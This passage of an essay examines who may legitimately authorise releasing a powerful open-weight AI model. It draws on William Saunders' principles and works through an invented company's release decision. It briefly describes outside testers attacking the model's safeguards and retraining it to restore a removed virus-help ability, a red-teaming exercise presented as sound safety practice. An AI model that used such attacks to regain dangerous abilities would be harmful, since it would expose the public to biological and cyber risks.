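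Such a licence would weaken the argument that regulation at home is pointless because China will never regulate, but it would do little to make a release legitimate. The ministry's main concerns are national security and competition with the United States, and Chinese voters cannot remove its leaders. A hospital in Kenya would have no say in the ministry's decision, or in one by the US Commerce Secretary.

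Since most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the dangerous releases likely in the next few years. The two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September, but neither arrangement commits them to refuse a release. An agreement would need to include other countries as they became able to build such models.

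### What a company can do on its own

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. In his 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, he advises people facing a high-risk decision to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for it as circumstances allow, and at a minimum to involve people without a conflict of interest. He worries about engineers as well as investors, because people who have spent years making something safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. He also argues that secrecy doesn't automatically excuse a company from consulting outsiders, since it can ask them about hypothetical models long before it has such a model.

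Saunders thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Estimated benefits of 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong, but ten times might be. He ranks evidence of safety from mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI, down to "vibes". Extensive tests that try and fail to bring out a dangerous ability rank somewhere in the middle. A patch that stops one dangerous behaviour without anyone understanding what caused it ranks lower.

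His experience also shows how outside review can fail when reviewers can neither block a release nor speak about it afterwards. Under the safety framework OpenAI adopted while he was there, an advisory group gave its opinion on a model, but the chief executive could overrule it. OpenAI's contracts at the time would also have let it fire a dissenting member and then press that person to sign an agreement not to discuss the dispute. OpenAI later took steps to undo these arrangements.

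Even good review does not give a company the right to make a decision that belongs to someone else. The man who sold his brother's car would still not have owned it if he had obtained three valuations first. A panel that a company appoints, pays and can dismiss has no more authority over a hospital than the company has.

The company's position improves if it gives up sole control over the decision, because part of the complaint against a releaser is that it can decide as it pleases. It could share that power by signing a contract under which it forfeits more than it could earn from a release if it publishes without an outside panel's consent. The panel would still have no public mandate, so its approval would give a release only weak support. Its refusal would be easier to accept, because it would only delay the release.

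These steps also help show whether an emergency exists in which someone without standing may act. A company that consulted nobody and tried nothing less drastic could hardly claim it had no alternative.

### One release, step by step

Suppose a company called Tern, in a country with no licensing law, has a model that finds security flaws as well as the best closed models did six months ago. Tern wants to publish the weights. All the figures below are invented.

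1. Tern asks whether the release would be dangerous as well as irreversible. The model could affect hospitals everywhere, their patients could not opt out, and experts disagree about the risk. If it were a small translation model, Tern could stop here and publish.

2. It looks for somebody with authority to decide. It carries out its duties under the EU's AI Act, since it will offer the weights in Europe, and asks its own government whether it objects. The government does not reply. Tern does not count this as permission.

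3. It pays outside testers to attack the model's safeguards and retrain it, as criminals could. They find that it can also give real help with dangerous viruses. Tern abandons this version and trains another without the virology data. The testers spend a month trying to restore the ability and fail, which is reasonable evidence but not proof.

4. It compares publishing with the best reversible alternative, which is to let vetted defenders use the model on Tern's servers.

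| Option | Yearly savings for defenders | Yearly harm from extra attacks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | $900 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| Give vetted defenders access | $700 million | $30 million | $670 million |

Compared with restricted access, publishing adds $270 million in harm but only $200 million in savings, even though its total benefits are three times its total harm.

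5. Tern considers what its rivals will do. It expects one to publish an equivalent model in five months, so its own decision would make a difference only until then. Over five months, publishing would add about $83 million in savings and $113 million in harm. The rival's plans make the net loss smaller, at about $30 million, but do not turn it into a gain. Tern also asks why other companies that could already have published such a model have not done so.

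6. It hands the decision to five outsiders, who receive the same fee whichever way they vote and are free to speak publicly. They include a hospital's security chief, a maintainer of open-source software and someone whose task is to argue for later generations. Publication needs four votes, so no single member has a veto. Three vote in favour, and Tern keeps the weights private.

7. It publishes the panel's reasons, including the minority's, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It gives defenders access and sets a new vote for six months later, so that the delay cannot quietly become permanent.

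By the second vote, the rival has published its model and many hospitals have repaired their software. Tern's release would now add perhaps $50 million a year in savings and $5 million in harm. Saunders suggests that this ratio of ten to one might be enough. Four of the five approve the release.

Supporters of open models could fairly object that Tern was allowed to publish only once its release no longer mattered much. If every developer followed the same steps, open models with strong hacking skills would appear later, and some small security teams would go without them in the meantime. The delay would be fair to those teams only if they were given restricted access.

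A hospital abroad could still object that it had no part in choosing the panel. Tern could show it the test results and the minority's reasons, and could truthfully say that people with nothing to gain had the power to stop the release and had once used it. If a public regulator with power over such releases were created, Tern should submit its next model to that regulator.
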